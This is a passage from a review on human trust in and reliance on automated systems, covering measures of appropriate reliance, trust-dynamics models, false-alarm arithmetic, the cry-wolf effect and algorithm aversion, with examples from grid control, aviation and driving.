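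### Comparison with an ideal user

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. The grid operator fails this test, with 79 against the software's 80. The test doesn't show whether she followed the software too much or too little. Her lower result suggests too little, but she accepted six wrong outputs that she could have rejected and rejected only five correct ones, which suggests too much.

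Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, attribute this kind of contradiction to grading each decision by its outcome. They compare the person with an ideal user who sees the same case, first answer and AI output. The ideal user knows the odds that each answer is right, but not which one is.

Suppose 12 of the 30 disagreements concern substations whose meters are known to drift. In those, the operator is right 8 times and the software 4 times. In the other 18, the software is right 16 times and the operator twice. An ideal user would follow the operator's first answer in the 12 and the software in the 18, and would get 8 + 16 = 24 of the disagreements right. With the 60 cases where both are right, that makes 84 correct decisions. The ideal user would still be wrong in six disagreements, but could not have known which six from the available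 information.

Guo and colleagues then split the operator's shortfall in two. They define her reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she follows the system, here 21 of 30, or 0.70. The ideal user's level is 18 of 30, or 0.60, so the operator over-relies. An ideal user forced to follow the software 21 times would take its side in the 18 and in any three of the 12, and would expect a total of 83. The baseline is the better of the two alone, which is the software's 80. Guo and colleagues measure both losses against the gain that was possible, 84 − 80:

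Reliance loss = (84 − 83) ÷ (84 − 80) = 0.25

Discrimination loss = (83 − 79) ÷ (84 − 80) = 1.00

Most of the operator's shortfall comes from following the software in the wrong cases. Little comes from following it too often, so telling her to trust it less would hardly help. She might do better if she were told about the drifting meters.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments, and it changed the interpretation of each. In a study by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from the human answers, so the experiment had little chance of showing a successful partnership. In a study by Bansal and colleagues using law-school admission questions, people with AI advice did better than either the AI or people working alone, but still much worse than the ideal user. Discrimination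 loss accounted for most of this shortfall. Guo and colleagues also found over-reliance, which Bansal and colleagues had suspected was the reason explanations failed to help, but it reduced performance very little.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again. Some answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and others saw the case and the recommendation together. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer therefore seems to change the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

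It is also hard to calculate how well an ideal user would perform. When every case is different, each combination of facts appears only once in the data, so a computer can match each one to the right answer in hindsight, and the estimate comes out too high. Guo and colleagues used this overoptimistic estimate, then checked their conclusions with a cautious one that groups similar cases. Their method also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't yet fit an operator who settles on a pump dose between her own figure and the system's.

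A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do worse than that when the AI was better than the person, and better when the person was. One would expect this if people can't reliably tell when the AI is wrong, because overriding a superior system is then more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. However, such an average can't separate reliance loss from discrimination loss.

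### What the measures need

Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and the ideal-user comparison all require the operator's own answer to be recorded before the advice is shown. Participants gave such an answer in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Like the switch ratio, these measures cannot be used when operators must act within seconds, and a driver supervising lane keeping may never form a separate answer about where the car should be.

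Researchers also need to know whether the automated output was correct, which the operator's action can hide. If a driver brakes after a collision warning and no collision follows, either the warning was false or the braking worked. Researchers can tell which in a simulator, where they decide whether there is an obstacle, but often can't from records of real driving.

The third requirement is enough failures. The grid operator's relative self-reliance of 0.40 rests on ten cases, and the 95% interval around it runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7. If a system gives one wrong output in a thousand, and the operator would have been right by herself on half of the wrong ones, collecting ten such cases would take about 20,000 outputs. Experimenters get enough cases by making the system fail far more often, as in the hotel-review study, where half of the advice was wrong. But people who see an error every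 few minutes have good reason to stay alert, so the reliance these experiments measure may not carry over to operators who see one a year.

The participants differ from operators too. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The tasks included judging loan applications, identifying birds, solving mazes and prescribing drugs, but not controlling a physical process. The measures also treat reliance as a response to a particular output, so they miss an operator who over-relies by not looking at the display for an hour. A plain count of errors gives a missed fault the same weight as an unnecessary inspection. Guo and colleagues' method can weight errors by how serious they are, provided someone can say how serious each one is.

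### Is calibration the right aim?

An operator can be well calibrated and still decide badly. When the grid operator and the software disagreed, she followed it 70% of the time, and it was right 67% of the time. Her reliance closely matched its performance on average, but she would have done better to follow it every time. More trust does not necessarily bring better judgement either. The dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to follow it both when it was right and when it was wrong.

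Some researchers think that calibration is the wrong goal for many decisions, even if it could be measured better. Chiou and Lee (2023), in *Trusting Automation*, proposed shifting attention from calibrating trust to making automation responsive to the people who work with it. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration makes sense only if someone can say whether an output was correct, the standard for judging it stays the same, and the goals and options are settled in advance. They imagine a hiker choosing between two paths as a storm approaches. An AI correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no shelter, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the advice was justified, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about, and turning back might have been wiser.

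Benk and Sokol make the same objection to Guo and colleagues, whose ideal user needs a predefined decision problem. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but criticize researchers for extending it from industrial automation to medicine, law and finance without checking whether it fits.

That concession covers much of what cyber-physical systems do. Whether a breaker is open or a car is about to leave its lane has a definite answer, even if nobody learns it in time. After a storm brings down several lines, however, controllers may have to decide which districts get power first, and a record of accurate fault diagnoses doesn't settle which ones should.

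Calibration is also worth keeping for practical reasons. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a system's errors follow no pattern that a person can detect, the most accurate policy is to follow either the person or the system, whichever is right more often. The operator then needs an accurate idea of the system's average performance and her own, and trying to pick out the errors will only make her less accurate. Many operators also have to decide whether to rely on a system before there is any output to judge. For example, a driver deciding whether to switch on lane keeping at the start of a wet stretch of motorway needs a sound estimate of how well it works in rain.

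## What raises or lowers trust, and how does it change with experience?

Hoff and Bashir divide trust in automation into dispositional, situational and learned layers. Before a driver switches on lane keeping in the rain, she may already trust it to some degree because she tends to trust machines in general (dispositional), because she is tired and glad of the help (situational), or because she remembers how the car behaved in last week's storm (learned). Hoff and Bashir based the distinction on 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013, containing 127 eligible studies in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal.

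A low trust rating can come from any of these layers, and the remedy depends on which one. A nurse who distrusts a new infusion pump because the old model was faulty may change her mind after a month of good service, while a colleague who distrusts all automation may need much longer. The layers classify the influences on trust but don't show how strong each one is. The review also included studies that measured trust-related behaviour instead of trust, so some of the influences may affect reliance without affecting trust.

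### Machine, person and context

Several meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, have estimated how strong these influences are. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) used 69 correlations from ten studies and 47 experimental effects from eleven. *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to automation in general, with 63 correlations from 16 studies and 164 group comparisons from 30. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) updated the analysis for robots. It covered 142 studies and 7,458 people, according to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), which is also the source of the 2021 figures below.

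In the table, r is a correlation, while d and g are the difference between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations. A d or g of 0.50 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

| Meta-analysis | Measure | Machine | Person | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 2011 | r | .24 (performance alone .34) | .09 | .11 |
| Robots, 2011 | d | .67 (performance alone .71) | −.02 | .47 |
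| Automation, 2016 | r | .41 | .16 | too few data |
| Automation, 2016 | g | .53 | .49 | too few data |
| Robots, 2021 | r | performance .60 | ability .27, traits .22 | team .27, task .17 |

The machine has the largest effect in every row, and wherever the reviews give a separate figure for its performance, that figure is the highest. This is the most robust result in the table, but how much larger the machine's effect is remains uncertain. The .71 for robot performance comes from only two experiments. The .34 is an average of five studies, and sampling error accounts for only about 3% of the variation between them. Hancock and colleagues give an interval of .25 to .43 for that average, but an interval that allowed for this variation would be much wider and would probably include zero.

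Performance's apparent lead over personality also depends on what researchers chose to vary. An experimenter can make one robot right 90% of the time and another only 60%, but doesn't set how much the personalities of student volunteers differ. Personality might show a larger effect in a more varied group of people. The questionnaires may also account for some of the link between performance and trust, since some, such as Körber's, ask directly about reliability.

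The evidence on personal factors is less settled. The 2011 figure of −.02 comes from only two studies, with effects of +.01 and −.88, which is too little to support any conclusion. In the 2016 review, personal factors mattered almost as much as the machine in comparisons between groups (.49 against .53), but much less in correlations (.16 against .41). This may be because experimenters can change a person's training or workload but not their personality, so the two kinds of study may have examined different personal factors.

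The 2021 review found that personal factors also matter, though less than the robot does. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, a study of rehabilitation with robots and computers, gives satisfaction with the interaction as an example. But people are presumably more satisfied with a robot that works, so some of the effect attributed to personal factors may come from the robot.

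The evidence on context is thin. Schaefer and colleagues could not calculate an effect for it. In the 2021 figures, the intervals for team factors (.15 to .38) and task factors (.07 to .27) overlap, so they do not establish that the team matters more than the task.

Features unrelated to performance can also raise trust. In the 2011 review, a robot's attributes, such as its personality, closeness to the person and resemblance to a human, had almost no correlation with trust (.03) but a medium effect on it in eight experiments (.47). *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) combined 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Reliability predicted trust, but so did human-likeness and some other factors unrelated to the AI's performance.

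Kaplan and colleagues expect designers to use these findings to build systems that elicit more or less trust as needed. Peter Hancock (2021), one of the team, was more wary in *Trust in AI*, a presentation to the US National Academies. He warned that the model could increase trust even in malevolent systems, and called the rigorous research in this area "threadbare". The team's analysis excluded samples from medical populations, so it provides little evidence about people who wear an insulin pump.

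More recent meta-analyses address narrower questions. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reports a correlation between the two, but results varied so widely between studies that the average is a poor guide to how an explanation will affect trust in a particular control room. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies and found that the perceived usefulness of AI influenced acceptance through trust and attitudes. They measured acceptance as people's intention to use AI, not observed use.

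### Faults in a pasteurisation plant

Almost all the studies that Hancock and colleagues reviewed in 2011 measured trust only once, after the person had finished with the robot. To track trust over time, Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust as the trials went on. The operators had to balance flow and heat to kill bacteria without spoiling the liquid, and they could do this by hand or leave it to automatic controllers.

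The researchers introduced both temporary and continuous faults. Trust fell when a fault occurred and later recovered, but neither change was immediate. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation containing four experiments with the plant, John Lee (1992) found that the effects of both kinds of fault were spread over several trials. Because trust lags behind changes in the machine's performance, an operator may still trust a controller too much just after it goes wrong and too little just after an engineer repairs it.

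Lee and Moray described this lag with a time-series model that calculates present trust from earlier trust, plant performance and the occurrence of faults. In the dissertation's second experiment, a model of the same type combined trust with operators' confidence in their own manual control and a constant bias for each person. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers.

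That is far more than the 2% or so that Patton's average correlation across people implies, but Lee's model follows the same operators over time and also includes their self-confidence and personal biases. Such models also use earlier values to predict later ones, so some of the fit may reflect habit. A third experiment found the same pattern with different faults, and showed that the personal biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. Dispositional trust therefore seems to persist even while an operator is learning about a particular machine.

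In the fourth experiment, operators monitored controllers more often when they did not trust them. This monitoring can protect an operator from the lag, because she watches most closely just after a failure.

Muir and Moray (1996) used a similar plant to study what trust consists of at different stages. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* summarises a theory that trust between people develops from predictability to dependability and finally to faith. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, with faith in the machine coming first.

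Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and did not get the same result. Their paper, *Revisiting human-machine trust*, reports that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. The entry *Trust in automation. Part II* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as the only replication of the study and records it as failed. The failure concerns the order of the stages, not whether trust falls after a fault. It is not very surprising, given how small Muir and Moray's samples were.

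### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model around three findings from earlier research. Present trust depends on previous trust, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as a person gains experience with the same machine.

The model keeps two running totals. One, a, represents good experiences with the machine, and the other, b, represents bad ones. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. The predicted trust is the average of that distribution:

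Trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. Four numbers therefore describe a person: the starting values of a and b, and the amounts added to each.

Suppose a grid operator begins with a = 8 and b = 2, so her trust in the alarm software is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80. Each correct output adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 3 to b. One missed fault raises b to 5 and lowers her trust to 8 ÷ 13, or 0.62. It then takes 12 correct outputs to bring her trust back to 20 ÷ 25, or 0.80.

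Failures would change her trust more than successes even if both added 1. From 0.80, a success would raise trust to 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82, while a failure would lower it to 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73, because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. So a sharp drop after a failure does not by itself prove that people give failures extra weight. The evidence for extra weight is that the amounts Guo and Yang estimated from participants' ratings were generally larger for failures than for successes.

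The model also predicts where trust will settle if the machine's reliability stays the same:

Long-run trust = (success rate × success amount) ÷ (success rate × success amount + failure rate × failure amount)

If the alarm software is right 90% of the time and the operator gives each failure three times the weight of a success, her trust settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. Any operator who gives failures more weight than successes will end up with a trust score below the reliability rate, however long she uses the system. This weighting may be reasonable, since a missed fault may do far more harm than a correct alarm prevents.

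### Early failures and obvious failures

Guo and Yang note that a machine's first failure may lower trust substantially, while a failure after more experience may not. In their model, this happens because the totals a and b grow with experience. Suppose a second operator has a = 80 and b = 20. Her trust is also 0.80, but the same missed fault lowers it only to 80 ÷ 103, or 0.78. She loses much less trust than the first operator, but she also needs 12 successes to return to 0.80. The number of successes needed depends on the level of trust before the fault, not on the amount of experience. If either operator had started at 0.90, she would need 27.

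In this model, an early failure lowers final trust no more than a late one. If the first operator sees one failure followed by 20 successes, she ends with a = 28, b = 5 and a trust of 0.85. She ends with the same values if the 20 successes come first. The model would not fit someone who clings to a bad first impression. Researchers could test the prediction by giving two groups the same successes and failures in different orders and comparing their final trust ratings.

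The model also gives every failure the same weight, though some damage trust more than others. If the software misses a fault that the operator could hardly have found herself, she may excuse the miss or never notice it. If it misses a line that is plainly dead on her own display, she will notice, and she may wonder what else it gets wrong. Raising the weight of this obvious failure from 3 to 6 would lower her trust from 0.80 to 0.50 and raise the number of successes she needs from 12 to 24.

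Some evidence suggests that people judge outputs against what they can see. *Trust in the Danger Zone* reports an experiment in which participants rated their trust in threat-assessing robots on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust averaged around 4 when the robot's verdict matched the visible level of danger, and about 2.5 when it did not. A mismatched verdict can still be correct, because the robot might have detected something that people could not see. If operators judge a system by what they can see, one that excels at hard cases but makes mistakes on easy ones may lose their trust on the hard cases, where they most need its help.

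### Repairing trust

In the Beta model, trust recovers only when the operator sees further successes. If she switches the software off after the missed fault, her trust stays at 0.62 even if an engineer fixes the software. Hancock and colleagues describe SWORD, a military robot that the US deployed to Iraq in 2007. Malfunctions had caused it to move unexpectedly, and although it was fully operational, soldiers never used it in the field because they didn't trust it to act safely. A demonstration or supervised use could have let them see it work at lower risk.

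Guo and Yang suggest another approach, in which a household robot detects an unexpected drop in its owner's trust and tries to win it back. They did not test any strategy for doing this, and their model has no term for an apology or an explanation.

An apology acknowledges the error but doesn't help an operator judge whether the next output will be right. An explanation can show her where the problem lies. If a driver learns that her car misread a tar seam because the sun was low, she can watch the car more closely in those conditions and keep trusting it elsewhere. A true explanation therefore makes her trust more specific, but a false or vague one might raise her trust rating just as much.

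Operators also learn from one another. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams of several people and robots. A person updates her trust in a robot after working with it and after hearing how much a teammate trusts it. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully. In a control room, a respected colleague's complaint could therefore lower an operator's trust in software that has never failed her.

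### How well the model predicts individuals

Guo and Yang tested their model on trust ratings from 39 people with an average age of 24.3. Each participant steered four simulated drones with a joystick and checked their images for threats, but could see only one of two displays at a time. The drones raised an alert when they detected a threat, with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials in a session of about an hour and could earn a bonus of up to $5.

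To predict one person's trust ratings, Guo and Yang first estimated typical values from the other 38 people. They then adjusted these to the person's first ten ratings and to every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for a model called Optimo. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Optimo because all three models used only the drones' performance and the trust ratings, while Optimo normally also uses the operator's behaviour, such as taking over from the machine.

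They did not compare the model with the simplest rule, which is to assume that trust stays at the last reported rating. Most participants' trust settled after the early trials, so that rule might have done quite well.

The model was meant to avoid repeatedly asking people for ratings, but its accuracy partly depends on how often they give them. The error was 0.059 with a new rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Increasing the number of initial ratings from five to 40 reduced the error only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.068. A designer who wants a system to adapt to its operator's trust would have to decide how often to interrupt the operator for a rating.

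People also differ widely around the average. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types. Bayesian decision makers changed their trust roughly as the model predicts, oscillators' trust swung up and down, and disbelievers' trust stayed low throughout. Four people almost always reported very low trust, even though the drones were right at least 70% of the time. The oscillators may just be people the model predicts badly rather than a distinct type, because the researchers used the model's own prediction error to form the groups.

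It is also unclear how far these results apply outside the laboratory. The drone operators were young and had little to lose, and each met many failures within an hour. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) used driving simulators in two studies of how drivers' trust changes. Simulators come closer to a real cyber-physical system, but a crash in one hurts nobody. The model also treats a false alarm and a missed threat as the same kind of failure. It assumes that the person learns at once whether the machine was right, but a grid operator may not find out for days, if at all.

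Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the machine's ability never changes. This assumption matters more the longer someone uses the machine. Suppose the wearer of an insulin pump starts with the same totals as the grid operator and then sees 10,000 correct doses. If the pump then fails three times in a row, the model predicts that her trust will fall only from 0.9998 to 0.9989, although a real wearer would probably suspect that something in the pump had broken.

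## Why do operators ignore alarms and advice that are correct?

Operators can ignore a correct alarm without being careless. When faults are rare, most alarms are false even if the equipment works well, and operators have to respond before they know whether an alarm is correct.

Suppose a fault occurs once in every 1,000 checks of a power grid. The alarm software detects 95% of faults, but it also raises an alarm on 5% of normal checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the software detects 95 of them. The other 99,900 checks produce 4,995 false alarms.

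Probability of a fault after an alarm = 95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

The positive predictive value of an alarm system is the share of its alarms that signal a real fault. Detecting every fault would raise this value only to 2.0%, because nearly all the alarms come from checks made when there is no fault. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 16%.

In air traffic control, a conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 such alerts from upper airspace in West Africa and judged 313 false. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of minimum-altitude warnings in US en-route control were nuisance alerts. They based the estimate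 partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it can't independently show that controllers were right to ignore those alerts.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Whether the grid operator should act on an alarm that is probably false depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability of a fault once the alarm has sounded, F the cost of acting when nothing is wrong, and M the cost of failing to act on a real fault. If she acts, her expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If she ignores the alarm, it is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

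Act when p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed fault costs 100 times as much as a needless action, the operator should act whenever the probability of a fault is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. The probability of a fault after an alarm is 1.9%, so she should act on every alarm, although she will be wrong about 53 times for each time she is right. Over 100,000 checks, acting on every alarm costs as much as 5,495 needless actions, including the cost of the five faults that the software misses. Ignoring every alarm costs as much as 10,000 needless actions.

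If a missed fault is only 20 times as bad as a needless action, the threshold for acting rises to 4.8% and she should ignore the same alarm. Acting on the alarm and ignoring it are equally good when the ratio is about 53 to 1. An observer who knows only that 98% of alarms are false therefore can't say whether ignoring them is a mistake.

The operator can often also check before she acts. If a check always reveals the truth, it is the best choice whenever it has a smaller downside than either alternative. A glance at a second display will usually meet that condition, but sending a crew to a distant substation may not.

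Under the rule, an operator who cannot check alarms would treat all alarms of the same kind alike. Instead, people sometimes follow alarms about as often as the alarms are right, a habit known as probability matching. If 70% of alarms are real, someone who follows a random 70% of them will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for someone who follows them all.

In an experiment reported in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* (Schuler and Yang, 2023), 41 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while an automated aid searched drone images for people. The aid's alarms were right 70% of the time, but the students had to work that out for themselves. They could switch screens to check the images or report a threat without looking. The average share of alarms that they followed unchecked rose from 29% in the first quarter of the session to 54% in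 the last. This looks like a drift towards probability matching, which means following alarms about as often as they are right, but few individuals behaved that way. Most had settled on a policy by the last quarter, when 16 students followed more than 90% of alarms unchecked and 15 followed fewer than 10%. Those 15 were not necessarily ignoring the alarms, since many may have looked at the images first.

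### Alarms and silence

An alarm system also gives information when it is silent, so the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with alarms from reliance on silence. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains that compliance should depend on the chance that an alarm is real, and reliance on the chance that a silent system has missed nothing.

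In the grid example, the system misses a fault in only five of the 94,910 silent checks, or about one in 19,000. Suppose the false-alarm rate doubles to 10% while detection stays the same. The chance that an alarm is real falls to 0.9%, which is just too low to justify acting even when missing a fault does 100 times as much harm as acting needlessly. The chance that a silent check has missed a fault rises only slightly, to about one in 18,000. The change therefore gives the operator a reason to ignore alarms without giving them a reason to start watching the meters when the system is quiet.

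Experiments suggest that people do not separate the two so clearly. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no aid. The others had an auditory alert that was either perfect, 60% reliable with mostly false alarms, or 60% reliable with mostly misses.

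When pilots were busy, those with the false-alarm-prone alert took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, while those with the perfect alert took 4.5 seconds and those with the miss-prone alert took 4. The 16 seconds was hardly better than the 19 that unaided pilots took to notice a failure. The false-alarm group then took about seven more seconds to respond, presumably because they were checking the gauges. Under this workload they detected only 42% of failures, compared with 58% for the miss-prone group and 92% for pilots with no alert.

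The pilots' eye movements during quieter periods partly fit Meyer's distinction. Pilots with the miss-prone alert spent 18.6% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 5.7% for those with the perfect alert. But pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert spent 11.3%, although that alert missed only one failure. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had made pilots distrust the system generally. With only ten failures per pilot, the evidence for this was weak.

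*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) tested the idea with aids that made far more errors. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Half of the 80 trials, each 30 seconds long, contained a failure. The false-alarm-prone aid raised 32 false alarms and missed no failures, while the miss-prone aid missed 32 failures and raised no false alarms.

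Misses did not affect compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect aid (0.41). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than those with no aid (0.91). They still accepted 93% of the correct alarms, so they mostly responded late rather than not at all. False alarms also made students rely less on the aid's silence. Before any alarm had sounded, these students tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid, which suggests they were already watching the gauge.

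Another possible explanation is that the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students had good reason to look at the gauge in advance and prepare for an alarm that was almost certain to come. Dixon and colleagues considered this, but thought that prepared students should have responded faster. They also suggested that false alarms may do more damage than misses because people notice false alarms at once but can overlook a miss.

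Wiczorek and colleagues made misses as visible as false alarms by telling participants after every trial whether they had been right. The 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, after a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". The reliability of the green cue did not affect how students responded to the red one. But when only 75% of red cues were right, students stopped using the green cue altogether, even though it was right 90% of the time. False alarms therefore seem to reduce reliance on "no threat" cues even when misses are just as visible, at least among students in a laboratory.

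False alarms are not the worse error in every system. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a tracking task and a traffic display that warned of possible collisions. In one experiment the warning system made equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and in another it made four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the second system, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. The two systems were tested in separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. Still, a short delay in responding can help when aircraft are converging slowly, because their paths become clearer with time.

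### Does an aid have to be right 70% of the time?

The best-known estimate of how reliable a diagnostic aid must be to be worth installing is 70%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 77%. It comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who gathered 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had helped significantly, hurt significantly or made no clear difference, then fitted a line through the scores to find the reliability at which harm turned to benefit. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75%, and add that people may keep using an aid below it when they would do better to ignore it.

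Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, and dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a crossover at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and without them there would be no crossover to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the experiment with 32 students described above.

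Reliability, defined here as the share of all outputs that are right, can also mislead because it counts the times the software correctly raised no alarm. The grid software is 95% reliable, although 98% of its alarms are false. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% reliable but useless. Rein and colleagues applied their criterion to a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The program passed if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and failed if they counted none of them.

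They found no clear relationship between an aid's benefit and the share of its alarms that were real. In one visual search experiment in their data, by St. John and Manes, only 23% of the aid's cues were right, yet people did much better with them than without. The participants had no other task, so a wrong cue probably did little harm. The 70% figure is better understood as an average over a small set of laboratory tasks than as a limit for designing a particular alarm.

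*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation that includes a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, gives a similar number. As alarms became more accurate, people followed more of them unchecked and checked fewer. The two trend lines cross where about 70% of alarms are real, and Schuler treats this as the point at which operators switch from checking to following. But the line for checking is based on only three papers, and the point where two averages cross doesn't show that any individual operator switches there.

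### The cry-wolf effect

Researchers use the term "cry-wolf effect" when false alarms make people slower or less likely to respond to true ones. Hospital staff call a related problem alarm fatigue. The slow responses in the drone and gauge experiments are examples of the cry-wolf effect, although those participants could at least look at the gauges.

Manzey and colleagues (2014) tested how much that matters in four experiments, which Schuler summarises. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were real. When they could not check alarms, many ignored nearly all of them, but only if half or fewer were real. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. They ignored more again when a second task gave them more work. This is roughly what the action threshold predicts, because an easy check is better than following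 or ignoring an alarm without checking, but checking is harder for a busy person.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied whether frequent false alerts lead working controllers to ignore true ones or respond to them more slowly. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities, and noted whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how quickly. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not ignore more true alerts or respond more slowly, and aircraft did not come too close more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

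That last finding probably explains much of the result. A controller who watches the radar continuously has usually seen the conflict developing, so the alert adds little to what she knows and doubting it does little harm. The study is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect in that setting but weaker evidence against a small one, because it compares false-alert rates at only five facilities, which may also differ in traffic and staffing. Controllers could respond differently where they can't easily tell one warning from another. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* describes how frequent false conflict alerts that share a sound with other warnings might lead controllers to disregard all of them.

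### Rejecting advice that is usually right

People also reject advice that they have seen outperform their own judgement or someone else's, so false alarms can't explain every rejection. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. In most of their experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do from their applications. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model forecast, and therefore make some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made similar mistakes.

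Losing some trust in a system after an error is reasonable, because the error is evidence that later outputs may also be wrong. But an operator makes a mistake if she switches to an alternative that errs more often. For example, a grid operator who goes back to reading the meters by hand after the system misses one fault should compare its miss rate with her own.

In other experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference, which they called algorithm appreciation. Participants made numerical estimates and then received advice. They adjusted their estimates further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

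The two results are compatible because participants in the appreciation experiments generally saw advice without learning how accurate it was, whereas those in the aversion experiments had seen the model make mistakes. Operators of cyber-physical systems regularly see errors and know their own jobs well, both of which seem to make aversion more likely. But forecasting a student's grades is very different from answering an alarm, and neither set of experiments involved a physical process.

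Confidence in one's own skill may be the more general cause. In the digit-search experiment, Wiczorek and colleagues scored how well students separated targets from non-targets, on a scale where 0 means guessing. Students with the better cues scored 2.39 in their last block, up from 1.18 in the preceding block without cues, but they would have scored 3.03 by copying the cue every time. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports similar underuse of an aid that scored 3, which corresponds to being right about 93% of the time if both kinds of error are equally likely. The performance of people working with it was close to that of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled, and they used its advice much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's.

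Clearer advice did not solve the problem. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, found that people used an aid just as inefficiently whether it presented its judgement as a raw signal level, a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio or a verbal description. Overconfidence would explain this result, as well as why the dermatologists kept most of their wrong first answers. A wish to do the task oneself would also explain both, and low scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

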